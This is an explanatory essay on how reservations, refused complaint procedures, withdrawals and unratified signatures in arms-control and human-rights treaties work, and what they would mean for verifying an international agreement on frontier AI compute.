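# Reservations, refused complaint procedures and unratified signatures in treaties on dangerous technology, and what they would do to AI verification

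## How a state joins a treaty in full, in part or not at all

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. It binds only the states that consent to it, and a state can often consent to only part of the text. Governments have done this with treaties on nuclear tests, chemical weapons, corruption and human rights. Partial consent matters most where a treaty depends on verification, the methods parties use to check each other's compliance. Much of that checking requires access that only the state being checked can give.

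The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1980), published by the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, sets out the general rules on joining a treaty. States adopted the convention in 1969, and it entered into force in January 1980. The United States is not a party. It still regards parts of the convention as stating customary law (rules that apply to states whether or not they have joined a treaty), according to a legal analysis on the Federation of American Scientists website.

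### From an adopted text to a binding duty

Negotiation ends when states adopt a text. At an international conference, adoption requires a two-thirds majority of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. Adoption does not bind any state, and the treaty then opens for signature, often for a limited period. A head of state, head of government or foreign minister can sign on their own authority, and anyone else needs "full powers", a document that authorises a named person to sign.

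For most multilateral treaties, a state that signs must also ratify before it is fully bound. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012), a state that signs subject to ratification takes on no positive duties under the treaty, but in the meantime it must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose, meaning its central aim. Some treaties let a state bind itself by signature alone, which is common in bilateral treaties but rare in multilateral ones.

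After signing, a government generally has no deadline for obtaining its parliament's consent and passing any legislation the treaty needs. People use "ratification" for both the national vote and the international act that follows, but only the international act has legal effect in relation to other states. For that act, the government must sign an instrument of ratification, a document that unambiguously expresses its intent to be bound. It must then deliver the instrument to the depositary, the government or organisation that keeps the official record of who has joined and on what terms. By 2012, the UN Secretary-General was the depositary for more than 550 multilateral treaties, and an instrument sent to him takes effect only when it is deposited in New York. Some states deposit an instrument of "acceptance" or "approval" instead. According to the IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary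 Terms*, these have the same legal effect as ratification, and the different names come from national constitutions.

A treaty that states have ratified may still bind no one, because it enters into force only when it meets the conditions in its own text. The statute of the International Criminal Court required ratification by any 60 states. The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, adopted in 1996, requires ratification by 44 named states and enters into force 180 days after the last of them ratifies. Kommersant's *Что такое ДВЗЯИ* ("What is the CTBT") counts 188 signatures and 179 ratifications, but only 35 of the 44 named states have ratified, so the treaty is still not in force. Press reports often call the 179 "parties". Under the Vienna Convention, a party is a state that has consented to a treaty already in force for it, so the 179 are "contracting states". An assessor who reads that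 a country is a party to a treaty should check which of the two it is.

A state that did not sign a treaty can join by accession, but only if the treaty provides for it or all the parties agree. Accession has the same legal effect as signature and ratification but requires only a single deposit. Disarmament treaties tend to open accession only after entry into force. The test ban treaty follows this pattern and is not yet in force, so Tonga, which joined in July 2026, signed and ratified it.

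Negotiators who fear a long wait can also provide for provisional application, under which states apply all or part of a treaty before it enters into force for them. This is a weaker commitment because, unless the states have agreed otherwise, any of them can stop applying the treaty by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party.

### Four ways of accepting less than the whole

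Here, "escape clause" means any device that lets a state join a treaty, or appear to join it, without accepting all its duties or procedures. (Some scholars use the term only for clauses that allow a temporary suspension.) There are four such devices.

A reservation is a statement, made when signing or joining a treaty, that excludes or changes the legal effect of some provisions for that state. Many states, for example, have joined the 1979 convention on discrimination against women on condition that their duties give way to domestic law. A treaty may forbid reservations, and any reservation must be compatible with the treaty's object and purpose. A statement that excludes or changes a provision's legal effect is a reservation whatever the state calls it. An interpretive declaration sets out how a state reads a provision and is not meant to change its effect, but governments sometimes use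 the name for statements that clearly do. The United Nations handbook reproduces one such dispute. In 2009 a state acceded to the convention on the rights of persons with disabilities with a "declaration" that it was not bound by any provisions incompatible with its own rules, and another state objected that this was an invalid reservation.

A state that refuses an optional complaint procedure is still bound by the treaty's main duties, but they cannot be enforced against it through that procedure. A complaint procedure lets a state or an individual bring an alleged breach before a treaty body, court or council. An opt-in procedure applies only to states that expressly accept it. For example, a state can join the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights without making the separate declaration that lets other states complain about it to the Human Rights Committee. An opt-out procedure,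 such as the dispute clause of the UN Convention against Corruption, applies to every party that does not refuse it when joining.

Reservations and opt-outs can overlap. The corruption convention, for example, calls a state's refusal of its dispute clause a reservation. Where a treaty has no opt-out clause, a state may try an ordinary reservation. Armenia did this in 2006 when it refused the dispute procedure in Article 66 of the Vienna Convention, as recorded in the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Chapter XXIII*.

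A state can also set conditions in its national law. Under the US Code, the President may deny a chemical weapons inspection of any facility in the United States if he determines that it may threaten national security. Legislatures can attach conditions when they approve a treaty. The US Senate claimed that it could approve treaties subject to reservations, even though the Chemical Weapons Convention prohibited reservations to its articles. When it approved the convention, it required the President to certify that the United States had told every other party of this claim.

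Signature without ratification is the most visible of the four. President Clinton signed the test ban treaty for the United States on 24 September 1996 (Council on Foreign Relations, *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*), but the country has still not ratified it. China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have also signed but not ratified it (The Korea Times, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, 2026).

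Withdrawal and breach can look similar from outside, since in each case a state is not doing what the treaty requires. The legal position is different:

| What the state has done | Is it a party? | Does it owe the duty? |
|---|---|---|
| Made a valid reservation | Yes | No, or only in altered form |
| Refused an optional complaint procedure | Yes | Yes, but others cannot use that procedure against it |
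| Set a condition in national law | Yes | Yes, in full |
| Signed without ratifying | No | No, apart from the interim duty of a signatory |
| Withdrawn | Not after the notice period | Not after the notice period |
| Breached the treaty | Yes | Yes |

Unless the treaty provides otherwise, a state that withdraws must leave the whole treaty, so it cannot normally drop the inspections and keep the rest. The test ban treaty requires a withdrawing state to give six months' notice and explain that "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests in jeopardy, as quoted in Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the comprehensive test ban treaty ctbt* (2026). If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, a state may leave only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and must give at least twelve months' notice. In 2023 Russia revoked its ratification of the test ban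 treaty, which was not yet in force. This does not fit neatly into any of these categories, but it put Russia in the same position as the United States.

A breach is a failure to perform a duty that the state still owes. If the breach is serious enough to count as "material", the other parties can, under certain conditions, suspend or terminate the treaty. They have no such remedy against a state that stays within a valid reservation, because that state has not breached the treaty. National conditions, which a state sets in its own law, are harder to classify. Under the Vienna Convention, a party may not use its internal law to justify failing to perform a treaty, so a statute that lets an official turn inspectors away does not reduce what the state owes. The state commits a breach only when the official uses that power.

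### What verification consists of

Verification covers several methods, and they depend on the inspected state to very different degrees.

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each party to make declarations, which here means factual reports rather than interpretive statements about the treaty. A state must declare any chemical weapons and related facilities it has had since 1946, and industrial sites that handle certain chemicals above set amounts, according to *Fundamental Provisions* by India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention. Routine inspections then check these declarations at the declared sites. Where a state stores or destroys chemical weapons, the convention's *Article IV* adds monitoring by instruments that stay on site. Neither method is much use for checking a site that the state has not declared.

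Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any party can request a challenge inspection of any location under another party's jurisdiction or control, declared or not. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the point of entry. The Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons can stop the inspection within 12 hours of receiving the request, but only if a three-quarters majority finds the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. The inspected state must let the inspectors in, but it may shield sensitive installations and data unrelated to the convention, an arrangement known as managed access. It may also refuse an observer from the requesting state. The final report includes any such refusal and an assessment of how much access the team received.

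A right to request an inspection is useless if no state exercises it. After the chemical attack on Douma, Syria, in April 2018, a US-led coalition launched airstrikes. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have requested a challenge inspection instead.

National technical means are a state's own satellites, sensors and other intelligence, which it can use without permission from the state under observation. The arms control agreements of the early 1970s relied on them because the Soviet Union objected to on-site inspection, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for new AI institutions. Whistleblowers can also act without the state's permission, though it may punish them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial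 Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, relies on them, on the reasoning that states would sign such an agreement only amid widespread alarm about AI, and that alarmed insiders would then come forward. That seems plausible for an open society but much less certain for a closed one. The commentary also proposes interviews with people who build and run data centres, which usually require the host government's cooperation.

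A state that joins a treaty without an escape clause gives its legal consent to inspections in advance, but it must still cooperate by admitting inspectors when they arrive. A reservation or a missing ratification removes the legal consent, while a national condition puts the cooperation in doubt.

The test ban treaty gives some idea of how far a verification system can get without that consent. In *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*, Chernenko's interview for Kommersant, the head of the treaty's preparatory organisation, Robert Floyd, said that its monitoring network can detect an explosion equivalent to 500 tonnes of TNT or more anywhere on Earth. That is about one-thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb. The network is over 90 per cent complete and already works, with 32 of its 337 facilities in Russia. But the treaty bans every nuclear explosion, however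 small, and Floyd expects that the sensors will never register those close to zero. On-site inspection is the last resort for suspicious cases below the threshold, but it becomes available only after the treaty enters into force. The unratified signatures have held that up, so for now inspections can only be rehearsed.

An agreement on frontier AI would probably depend more on intrusive verification. It would cover advanced chips and the data centres that house them, which a government would have to declare and open to inspection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives as examples physical inspections to count chips, and re-running a computation to confirm that it was what the operator reported. Satellites cannot do either of these. Less intrusive versions, such as checking randomly chosen racks for tampering with remote monitoring equipment, still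 require inspectors to enter the building.

### The order of the tasks

Someone judging an existing acceptance needs only the first task below. A drafter needs all of them, in order, because each choice depends on the earlier ones.

1. Establish what the state has accepted, from the depositary's record, the wording of its statements and its national law.
2. Decide whether the agreement will allow reservations and, if so, to which provisions, in the light of how states have used reservations and opt-outs before.
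3. Decide which complaint and dispute procedures will bind every party and which will be optional.
4. Write the inspection clauses so that national conditions cannot narrow them.
5. Settle what happens while important states have signed but not ratified.
6. Test the finished text clause by clause against the ways in which a reluctant state could use it.

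## Checking what a state has accepted

An assessor starts with the depositary's record, then checks the state's own statements and the treaty's rules on reservations, and only then looks at how other states reacted. This order can save effort. For example, if the treaty prohibits a reservation, other states cannot make it valid by accepting it.

Most of the rules on reservations are in Articles 2 and 19 to 23 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, as printed by the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office. The International Law Commission, the UN's expert body on the development of international law, tried to fill the gaps in these rules with a long set of guidelines. It considered 14 reports on the subject between 1998 and 2010 and adopted the final guidelines in 2011. The Centre for International Law's *2011 Guide to Practice on Reservations to Treaties* (2011) is an unofficial copy.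 The guidelines do not bind states. They carry more weight than the commentaries printed with them, according to the introduction by the International Law Commission (2011).

### The depositary's entry

A depositary's list normally gives the date each state signed and the date and kind of any later instrument, such as ratification or accession. A signature date with nothing beside it usually means that the state has not ratified. Even after a state deposits an instrument, the treaty may not yet be in force for it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, takes effect for a new party 30 days after deposit.

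The state's statements usually appear after the list of participants. A reservation must be in writing, and the depositary sends it to the contracting states and to others entitled to join. The depositary checks that the reservation is in proper form and can raise any problem with the state. It does not rule on whether the reservation is valid, so its listing proves only that the state made it.

The assessor should also check when a reservation was made. A state that makes a reservation when signing must normally confirm it when ratifying, unless the treaty expressly allows reservations at signature. If a reservation that needs confirmation appears beside the signature but not the ratification, the assessor should ask whether the state still relies on it. A state that has already ratified cannot add or widen a reservation unless the treaty allows it or no contracting state opposes the change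 within twelve months. Pellet (1998) explains in *Third report on reservations to treaties* that without a time limit on reservations, a party could call its obligations into question whenever it liked.

A state can make an interpretive declaration at any time unless the treaty sets a limit. The assessor should therefore carefully read any "declaration" made years after ratification, because the state may be attempting a reservation that it can no longer make. A state can also withdraw all or part of a reservation at any time without the consent of other states, so the assessor should check for later notices of withdrawal.

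### Reading statements for their effect

Article 2(1)(d) classifies a statement by its intended legal effect, whatever the state calls it, so the reader has to identify that effect by reading the statement in good faith and giving its words their ordinary meaning.

The table uses the example of a treaty that requires each party to admit inspectors to a site within 24 hours of a request. It applies the Guide to six statements that a joining state might make about that duty.

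| Statement | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "We read 'site' as including rented premises." | Interpretive declaration | It clarifies a term and leaves the duty as it was |
| "We will admit inspectors within 72 hours." | Reservation | It changes the duty |
| "We will supply continuous sensor data, which we consider equivalent to access." | Reservation | It replaces the duty with another, even if the state thinks the two are equal |
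| "The treaty's inspection provisions do not apply to our overseas territories." | Reservation | It excludes territory that those provisions would otherwise cover |
| "We join only on the basis that '24 hours' means working hours." | Conditional interpretive declaration | The state's consent depends on its reading, so the rules on reservations apply |
| "Our interior ministry will escort inspectors." | Neither | It describes domestic arrangements and does not affect other states' rights |

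The third statement is the most likely to cause trouble in an agreement on AI. A government could plausibly offer remote monitoring of a data centre in place of visits and call this a technical improvement. Whatever its merits, the offer is a reservation, and the other states should treat it as one.

When a treaty prohibits reservations, a statement is initially presumed not to be one, but its effect still determines whether it is. The International Law Commission says that whether a statement fits the definition does not depend on whether the treaty permits it. Governments have an obvious reason to prefer the word "declaration" in these treaties. The members of the European Community all made declarations, as members, to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which does not allow reservations to its articles. Pellet cites these declarations among his examples of states coordinating the wording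 of reservations.

### The treaty's own clause, then its object and purpose

Under Article 19, a state may not make a reservation if the treaty prohibits it or permits only specified reservations that do not include it. Otherwise, the reservation must be compatible with the treaty's object and purpose.

The last test is whether a reservation is compatible with the treaty's object and purpose. It comes from an advisory opinion that the International Court of Justice gave in 1951 on the Genocide Convention, which has no clause on reservations. Several states had attached reservations to the convention, and other states had objected. The older rule required every party to accept a reservation. A League of Nations committee had said that without unanimous acceptance, both the reservation and the signature it came with were void. The Court said instead that a state could be a party despite some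 objections, provided that its reservation passed the compatibility test.

The Court left each state to judge compatibility "individually and from its own standpoint", in a passage quoted by the International Law Commission (2010). The main weakness of this test is that two governments can reach opposite conclusions about the same reservation and act on them, and often no court has the power to settle the matter.

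In its opinion, the Court expected states to object only to reservations they thought incompatible. The Vienna Convention lets states object for any reason, including political convenience, as the International Law Commission explains. An objection is therefore weak evidence that a reservation is invalid. A government may also stay silent because it has not looked at the reservation, so silence is weak evidence that the reservation is valid.

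A reservation is usually understood to fail the test if it damages something so essential that the treaty loses its point. A refusal to admit any inspectors would fail in a treaty whose main purpose is inspection. Extending the deadline for access from 24 to 72 hours is harder to judge, because the effect depends on what the inspected state could hide in the extra two days. Heavy equipment may be difficult to move in that time. An operator could delete computer logs in minutes, so even the original deadline may be too long to protect them, and the reservation makes little difference for logs. The assessor therefore needs technical as well as legal advice.

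### Four states and one deadline

Suppose A joins the 24-hour treaty and reserves the right to take 72 hours. B says nothing for twelve months after learning of the reservation. C objects. D also objects and declares that it will have no treaty relations with A. Assume that the reservation is valid, that the treaty has no special rule on reservations, and that neither exception described below applies.

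| Pair | Deadline for access | Rest of the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 72 hours in both directions | Applies |
| A and C | Neither 24 nor 72 hours; A and C probably still owe each other access | Applies |
| A and D | None | Does not apply |
| B and C | 24 hours | Applies |
| B and D | 24 hours | Applies |
| C and D | 24 hours | Applies |

B's silence counts as acceptance under Article 20(5), which gives a state twelve months from notification to object, or until it joins the treaty if that is later. A later objection lacks its full legal effect, and a state that has accepted a reservation cannot withdraw its acceptance. Because reservations work in both directions, B may also take 72 hours when A asks for access to a site in B. B's acceptance also makes A a contracting state, since Article 20(4)(c) requires only one other contracting state to accept the reservation. A then counts towards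 the number of states needed for entry into force, so a treaty can reach that number with states that have accepted different deadlines.

The position between A and C is less clear. C's objection stops A from relying on the 72-hour deadline, but it does not restore the 24-hour one. Under Article 21(3), the provision does not apply between the two states "to the extent of the reservation". The Guide confirms that where a valid reservation changes a duty, the changed provision does not bind the two states either. A's reservation concerns only timing, so the better reading is probably that A still owes C access, with no fixed deadline and only the general duty to perform treaties in good faith. A could reply that the deadline and the access are parts of one duty and that it owes C neither. C's right to access is therefore less certain than that of B, which did not object.

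C's one stronger option is to exclude other provisions that are sufficiently linked to the reserved one, if this would not defeat the treaty's object and purpose between the two states. For example, C might refuse to let A request inspections of C's sites. A would then have twelve months to decide whether to end treaty relations with C altogether. C cannot hold A to 24 hours, because a state with a valid reservation does not have to comply as if it had never made the reservation.

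D's objection has the most drastic effect because it keeps the treaty from applying between D and A. D must state that intention definitely before the treaty would otherwise enter into force between them. An ordinary objection today leaves the rest of the treaty in place, but under the 1960s drafts any objection kept the treaty from applying between the two states unless the objecting state said otherwise. A no longer owes D declarations, access or anything else under the treaty, so if D objected because it distrusted A, it has given up its legal means of checking A's compliance.

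The last three rows of the table are simple. A's reservation has no effect on duties that the other states owe each other.

### When an agency does the inspecting

This arrangement makes some sense if A and B inspect each other, but it works badly if an international agency sends the inspectors on behalf of all the parties.

Suppose the agency plans a routine visit to a data centre in A. B has accepted a 72-hour wait, C has no agreed deadline, and D has no treaty relations with A. The inspectors can arrive only once, and nobody can say which of these positions determines when. A will argue for the longest wait. After the visit, the agency must either send D a report on a state that has no treaty obligations to it, or leave D out and run separate channels for one inspection.

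Reciprocity also fails as a check on reservations. Between two states, the drawback of making a reservation is that the other side can use it as well. B could try to respond in kind by making the agency's inspectors wait 72 hours, but the delay would also affect C and D, to which B still owes access within 24 hours. The Guide recognises that some duties are unsuited to reciprocal application because of their nature or the treaty's purpose. In those cases, the other parties' duties stay as they were. If agency inspections are among these duties, as they probably are, A gains an advantage with no matching drawback, because it can take 72 hours while everyone else must open their sites within 24.

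Two exceptions in Article 20 help a little. Under one, if the treaty also founds the agency, a reservation needs acceptance by the agency's competent organ, such as the body that admits members. That organ cannot accept by staying silent, although admitting the state counts as acceptance. Objections by individual members have no legal effect, so the same decision applies to every member, which suits inspectors much better. The political weakness is that an organ that wants a large membership may accept a long delay to get an important state in. Before such a treaty enters into force, the rule is looser, and a reservation is accepted if no signatory objects within twelve months.

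The other exception covers treaties among a limited number of states, where each agreed to join only on condition that all would apply the whole text. A reservation then needs acceptance by every party, so a single objection keeps the reserving state out. An agreement among the few countries able to train frontier AI models could well qualify, but that depends on what "appears" from the number of negotiators and the treaty's purpose. A sentence in the treaty could settle the question, so leaving it to inference would be unwise.

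### When the reservation is invalid

If A's reservation is invalid, because the treaty prohibits it or because a 72-hour delay would defeat the treaty's purpose, there are two main possibilities. A might be a party with the full 24-hour duty, as if it had never made the reservation. Lawyers call this severability, since it separates the reservation from A's consent. Alternatively, A's consent might fail along with the reservation, so that A is not a party.

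According to Pellet (2010), in *Fifteenth report on reservations to treaties*, the Vienna Convention has no explicit rule on the effects of invalid reservations, and its drafting history does not supply one. In 1968 the United States proposed wording that would have kept prohibited reservations out of the system of acceptances and objections. The proposal went to the drafting committee but did not appear in the final text, and the conference records do not explain why.

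Human rights bodies were among the first to have to decide what happens when a state's reservation to a treaty is invalid. In the Belilos case of 1988, heard by the European Court of Human Rights, a Swiss police board had fined a woman over an unauthorised demonstration. Switzerland relied on an "interpretive declaration" about the right to a fair hearing. The Court treated the declaration as a reservation, found it invalid and held Switzerland to the fair-hearing article in full. This was easier because Switzerland had accepted that the convention bound it whether or not the declaration was valid.

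In its General Comment 24 of 1994, the Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, claimed the authority to decide whether reservations to the Covenant were compatible with its object and purpose. It also concluded that an unacceptable reservation could generally be severed, leaving the state bound as if it had never made the reservation. It reasoned in part that human rights treaties are not exchanges of promises between pairs of states, so objections by other governments are a poor guide to whether a reservation is valid. Agency inspections raise a similar difficulty, although they benefit the other parties to the treaty rather than individuals.

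The United States, the United Kingdom and France all disputed this. The United States replied that its reservations were an integral part of its consent and could not be severed, so if they were ineffective, its whole ratification might be void. France similarly argued that if a reservation was incompatible with the treaty, the only possible conclusion was that the state's consent was invalid. Pellet records that the United Kingdom accepted, at least in principle, that the Vienna rules did not cover impermissible reservations. But it argued that a state with a fundamentally incompatible reservation could not count as a party unless it withdrew the reservation.

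Severability is hard to reconcile with the principle that treaties rest on consent, because it holds a state to a duty it expressly refused. But the governments' answer lets a state make an unlawful reservation, enjoy the standing of a party for years and then, when challenged, deny that it ever joined.

Under the 2011 guidelines, an invalid reservation is void whether or not anyone objects. Another state's acceptance does not make it valid. The International Law Commission gave the reason in 2010: two states may not modify a treaty between themselves in a way that is incompatible with its purpose. Under guideline 4.5.3, the treaty then binds the reserving state without the reservation, unless the state has said that it intends otherwise or other evidence establishes that it does. The state may declare at any time that it does not intend to be bound on those terms. If a treaty monitoring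 body finds the reservation invalid, the state "should" make any such declaration within twelve months.

Under this approach, A would owe access within 24 hours, and B's silence would make no difference. But A could answer an inspection request by declaring that it had never agreed to join without its reservation. That might let it leave at once, while a party using the withdrawal clause would have to give months of notice. This danger seems greater in a security treaty than in a human rights treaty, because A is likely to have something to hide when it is challenged. The twelve-month limit gives little protection, because it is only a recommendation and does not start until a monitoring body has given its view.

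Someone also has to decide that the reservation is invalid. The Guide allows the contracting states, dispute settlement bodies and monitoring bodies to assess its validity, each within its own powers. A court with binding jurisdiction can settle the matter for the states before it. A monitoring body's view has only the legal force of the document that contains it. If the treaty gives nobody the power to decide, A will keep claiming 72 hours and C 24. An assessor should then record A's acceptance as disputed rather than complete.

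### Instruments that a state takes back

Even a correct reading of the list can be out of date within days. On 29 December 2017 Palestine deposited its instrument of accession to the Chemical Weapons Convention. The UN Secretary-General announced this on 2 January, and Palestine was due to become the 193rd party on 28 January. On 11 January he told UN members that Palestine had withdrawn the instrument on 8 January, so the accession never took effect.

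Arms Control Law's *Palestine’s withdrawal of its instrument of accession to the CWC (Part 2)* (2018) describes the case but gives no definite explanation for it. The withdrawal surprised diplomats and staff of the convention's organisation. Palestine may not have prepared for the detailed declarations due within 30 days of the convention taking effect for it. There were also rumours of outside pressure, but no evidence for them. The episode concerns only that instrument, and the current list shows Palestine's position today.

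The withdrawal was also legally unusual. The Secretary-General's published practice was to let a state take back its instrument until the treaty entered into force, on the view that no state was definitely bound before then. The Chemical Weapons Convention had been in force for more than twenty years, although not yet for Palestine. Arms Control Law suggests that the Secretary-General's acceptance of the withdrawal may have set a precedent.

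In older cases it is easier to see that states withdrew in order to rejoin with a reservation or declaration. Greece accepted the convention that set up the UN's maritime organisation in December 1950, withdrew its acceptance in March 1952 and accepted again in December 1958, this time with a reservation. Spain joined a customs convention on private aircraft and pleasure boats in July 1958, withdrew that October before the convention entered into force, and later rejoined with a reservation. Italy and Luxembourg withdrew their ratifications of the 1995 UN Fish Stocks Agreement and ratified it again in 2003 with declarations, alongside other members of the European Union.

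By starting again, Greece and Spain complied with the rule that a state must make its reservations when it consents to a treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention bars reservations to its articles, so Palestine could have used this method only for the annexes, which contain the detailed inspection rules. Its reservation would also have had to be compatible with the convention's object and purpose.

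When a treaty takes years to get enough ratifications, a government has more time to ratify early, take the credit and encourage others to follow, then replace its instrument with a narrower one shortly before the duties begin. Drafters can prevent this by including a clause that allows a state that has deposited an instrument to leave only through the withdrawal procedure, even before entry into force. Where a treaty has no such clause, the assessor should read the depositary's individual notifications as well as the current list, compare any second instrument with the first, and note the date of the check.

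## What studies of reservations and opt-outs have found

A drafter deciding whether to allow reservations needs to know how often states make them, which states do so, and which clauses they choose. Political scientists have counted reservations in several large sets of treaties. Most of the data concern human rights treaties, where governments make far more reservations than elsewhere. There is much less evidence on security agreements.

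### How often states make reservations

The broadest comparison is a working paper by Koremenos and Hong (2012), *Explaining Away the Human Rights Dummy*. They compared the number of reservations across four fields in a random sample of 234 international agreements from a research project on how states design treaties.

| Field | Agreements | No reservations | 1 to 5 | More than 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
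| Economics | 103 | 99% | 1% | 0% |
| Environment | 43 | 98% | 2% | 0% |
| Human rights | 41 | 68% | 20% | 12% |
| Security | 47 | 87% | 9% | 4% |
| All | 234 | 91% | 6% | 3% |

Differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance. However, the security row is based on about six agreements with reservations, and one more or fewer would change its percentage by two points.

The figure of 13 per cent for security agreements with reservations probably understates the rate to expect for a treaty with many members. The sample includes agreements between two states, such as a 1971 settlement in which Egypt compensated the Netherlands for nationalised property. These agreements rarely have reservations, because a reservation to a two-party agreement amounts to a request to renegotiate it. Including them lowers the share of agreements with reservations in every field where two-party agreements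 are common.

The absence of reservations also does not prove that states accepted a treaty in full. Some treaties forbid reservations, and arms control, labour and environmental treaties tend to give their members flexibility in other ways. A state that narrows inspections through its own statutes would not appear in the table.

The reservation rate also depends heavily on what is counted. About a third of the human rights agreements in the sample have at least one reservation. A dataset on ten human rights treaties instead pairs each state with individual treaty provisions, and records 1,013 reservations in 77,821 observations, or about 1.3 per cent. The second figure is closer to what a drafter wants to know, which is how likely a given state is to reserve on a given clause. But an average over thousands of provisions could hide a high rate on the few that matter for verification.

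Loose labelling also makes these statements harder to count. When The Commonwealth compiled states' human rights commitments, it found that the records did not always distinguish clearly between reservations and declarations. Some researchers avoid the problem by counting all such statements together. This gives higher totals than counting only reservations, so figures from studies that use different methods are not directly comparable.

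### Commitment or avoidance

There are two main explanations for why governments make reservations to treaties. Under the commitment explanation, a government that intends to comply reads the text closely, openly excludes the clauses that conflict with its law or constitution, and keeps to the rest. Under the avoidance explanation, a government wants the credit for joining without the duties it would find burdensome.

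Neumayer (2007), in *Qualified Ratification*, tested these explanations on six core human rights treaties. He counted reservations together with declarations and "understandings", which is what some governments call statements of how they read a clause. Liberal democracies should make more of these statements than other states if reserving is a sign of commitment, and fewer if it is a way of avoiding duties, although supporters of the second view might expect differences among the democracies themselves. Neumayer found that liberal democracies made more, and he concluded that the results strongly favoured the commitment explanation.

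Liberal democracies may have more reason than other states to avoid treaty duties, whereas that conclusion depends on their having less. Where courts are independent, a person can use a treaty against the government in court and win, so the government takes a risk by making a promise it cannot keep. A government that controls its courts can make the same promise without that risk.

Hill (2016), in *Avoiding Obligation*, developed this argument by measuring how well each country's law already protected civil, political and personal integrity rights, and considering how likely its courts were to enforce a treaty. Governments were more likely to enter reservations when their own legal standards were laxer than the treaty's and their courts were likely to enforce it.

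| | Courts likely to enforce the treaty | Courts unlikely to enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| **Domestic law already meets the standard** | Little reason to reserve, since the treaty asks for nothing new | Little reason to reserve |
| **Domestic law falls short** | Reservation most likely | Little reason to reserve, since the treaty will change nothing at home |

Anyone who judges acceptances from the depositary's list should worry about states in the bottom right-hand cell. Such a state can join without reservations and carry on as before, yet its entry will look better than that of a state in the bottom left-hand cell, which has stated exactly what it will not do. Hill concludes that states are more likely to adopt human rights treaties in full when the treaties will not create genuine legal constraints at home.

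McKibben and Western (2018), in *‘Reserved Ratification’*, studied which kinds of reservation governments choose. They built a dataset of reservations to human rights treaties registered with the United Nations and used event history analysis, which estimates how likely an event is at each point in time. They argue that presidents and ministers anticipate the trouble a treaty could cause them at home and choose reservations to prevent it. Their choice depends on their existing policies and on their relations with the legislature and the courts. This fits Hill's account, and it suggests that a reservation is often better evidence of a government's domestic opposition than of its attitude to other states.

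Neumayer's and Hill's results are compatible. In both, the states that enter reservations tend to be those that expect a treaty to have some effect on them. The two disagree about motive, and a count of reservations cannot settle that because a conscientious government and an evasive one may enter the same reservation when they join.

An assessor usually doesn't need to decide why a state made a reservation. If a state has excluded its military data centres from inspection, inspectors have no right to enter them, whether the government had constitutional concerns or something to hide. Motive matters more for predicting what the state will do next. A government committed to the treaty can be expected to perform the duties it accepted and withdraw the reservation once its domestic law allows.

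### Which clauses attract reservations

Studies that compare countries cannot explain why a government reserves on some clauses of a treaty but not others. Zvobgo, Sandholtz and Mulesky (2020), in *Reserving Rights*, therefore compared provisions, recording the reservations to each paragraph of the ten core human rights treaties. As they expected, they found more reservations to "demanding" provisions, which they define as strong and precise obligations that require action at home.

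The Convention against Torture's ban on sending people to a country where they would be in danger of torture is demanding in this sense, because it is absolute and specific and obliges the government to change what its immigration officials do. A duty to admit inspectors to a named type of building within 24 hours would also be demanding. If the pattern holds for other kinds of treaty, drafters should expect reservations to the clauses that make verification work.

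Within human rights, more precise clauses attract more reservations, which seems to conflict with the comparison between fields. Human rights agreements have more reservations than security agreements, but their texts are vaguer. Koremenos and Hong rated 15 per cent of human rights agreements as very precise, compared with 36 per cent of security agreements, and 39 per cent as vague to some degree, compared with 19 per cent in security.

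The two findings can both be true because they answer different questions. Within one treaty, a government reserves where the text pins it down. Across fields, something else makes states want both looser texts and more reservations, and Koremenos and Hong tried to identify it. They use two concepts from the theory of cooperation:

- A **distribution problem** exists when several agreements are possible and states strongly prefer different ones. Dividing a fixed salmon catch between Canada and the United States is an example.
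- A **coordination problem**, in their narrow sense, exists when states must settle on exactly one outcome to benefit from cooperating. A near miss may leave a state worse off than no agreement at all.

Two of their examples show the difference. If a treaty on child labour leaves "child" undefined, one state may protect everyone under 18 and another only those under 15. The stricter state would prefer the other to match it, but still gains from the other's partial ban. A nuclear arms treaty that required superpowers only to "reduce" their missiles would be dangerous, because the side that cut more deeply could end up weaker than if it had never joined.

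Reservations are an easy solution to a distribution problem, but they may ruin an agreement that has to solve a coordination problem. Koremenos and Hong therefore expected reservations to be most common where there is a distribution problem without a coordination problem. They found distribution problems in 56 per cent of human rights agreements and coordination problems in only 5 per cent. For security agreements the figures were 26 and 45 per cent. Once they took account of these problems and the number of parties, the difference in reservations between human rights and other fields essentially disappeared.

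This helps a drafter more than the raw percentages do, because the drafter can ask whether partial performance of the clause by another state is still worth having, rather than go by the name of the field. But it depends on researchers' judgments about which problems each agreement involved, and they recorded a problem only if it was present to a high degree. A researcher who already knew the text of an agreement might have found it hard to judge the problem behind it independently.

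### Whether reservations last

If reservations mainly give states time to adjust, their number should fall over the years. Koremenos and Hong predict this, but their evidence is anecdotal. Data on nine human rights treaties between 1966 and 2014 provide better evidence, and link withdrawals of reservations to two kinds of outside pressure.

Objections by other states are one factor associated with the withdrawal of reservations. Each additional objection was associated with a rise of roughly one percentage point in the chance that a state would withdraw its reservation, and the effect levelled off after a handful of objections. The effect is modest and the pressure is usually weak, since reserved provisions drew an average of only 1.8 objections. The Netherlands, Sweden, Germany, Finland and Norway objected most often, so a treaty without them might see fewer objections.

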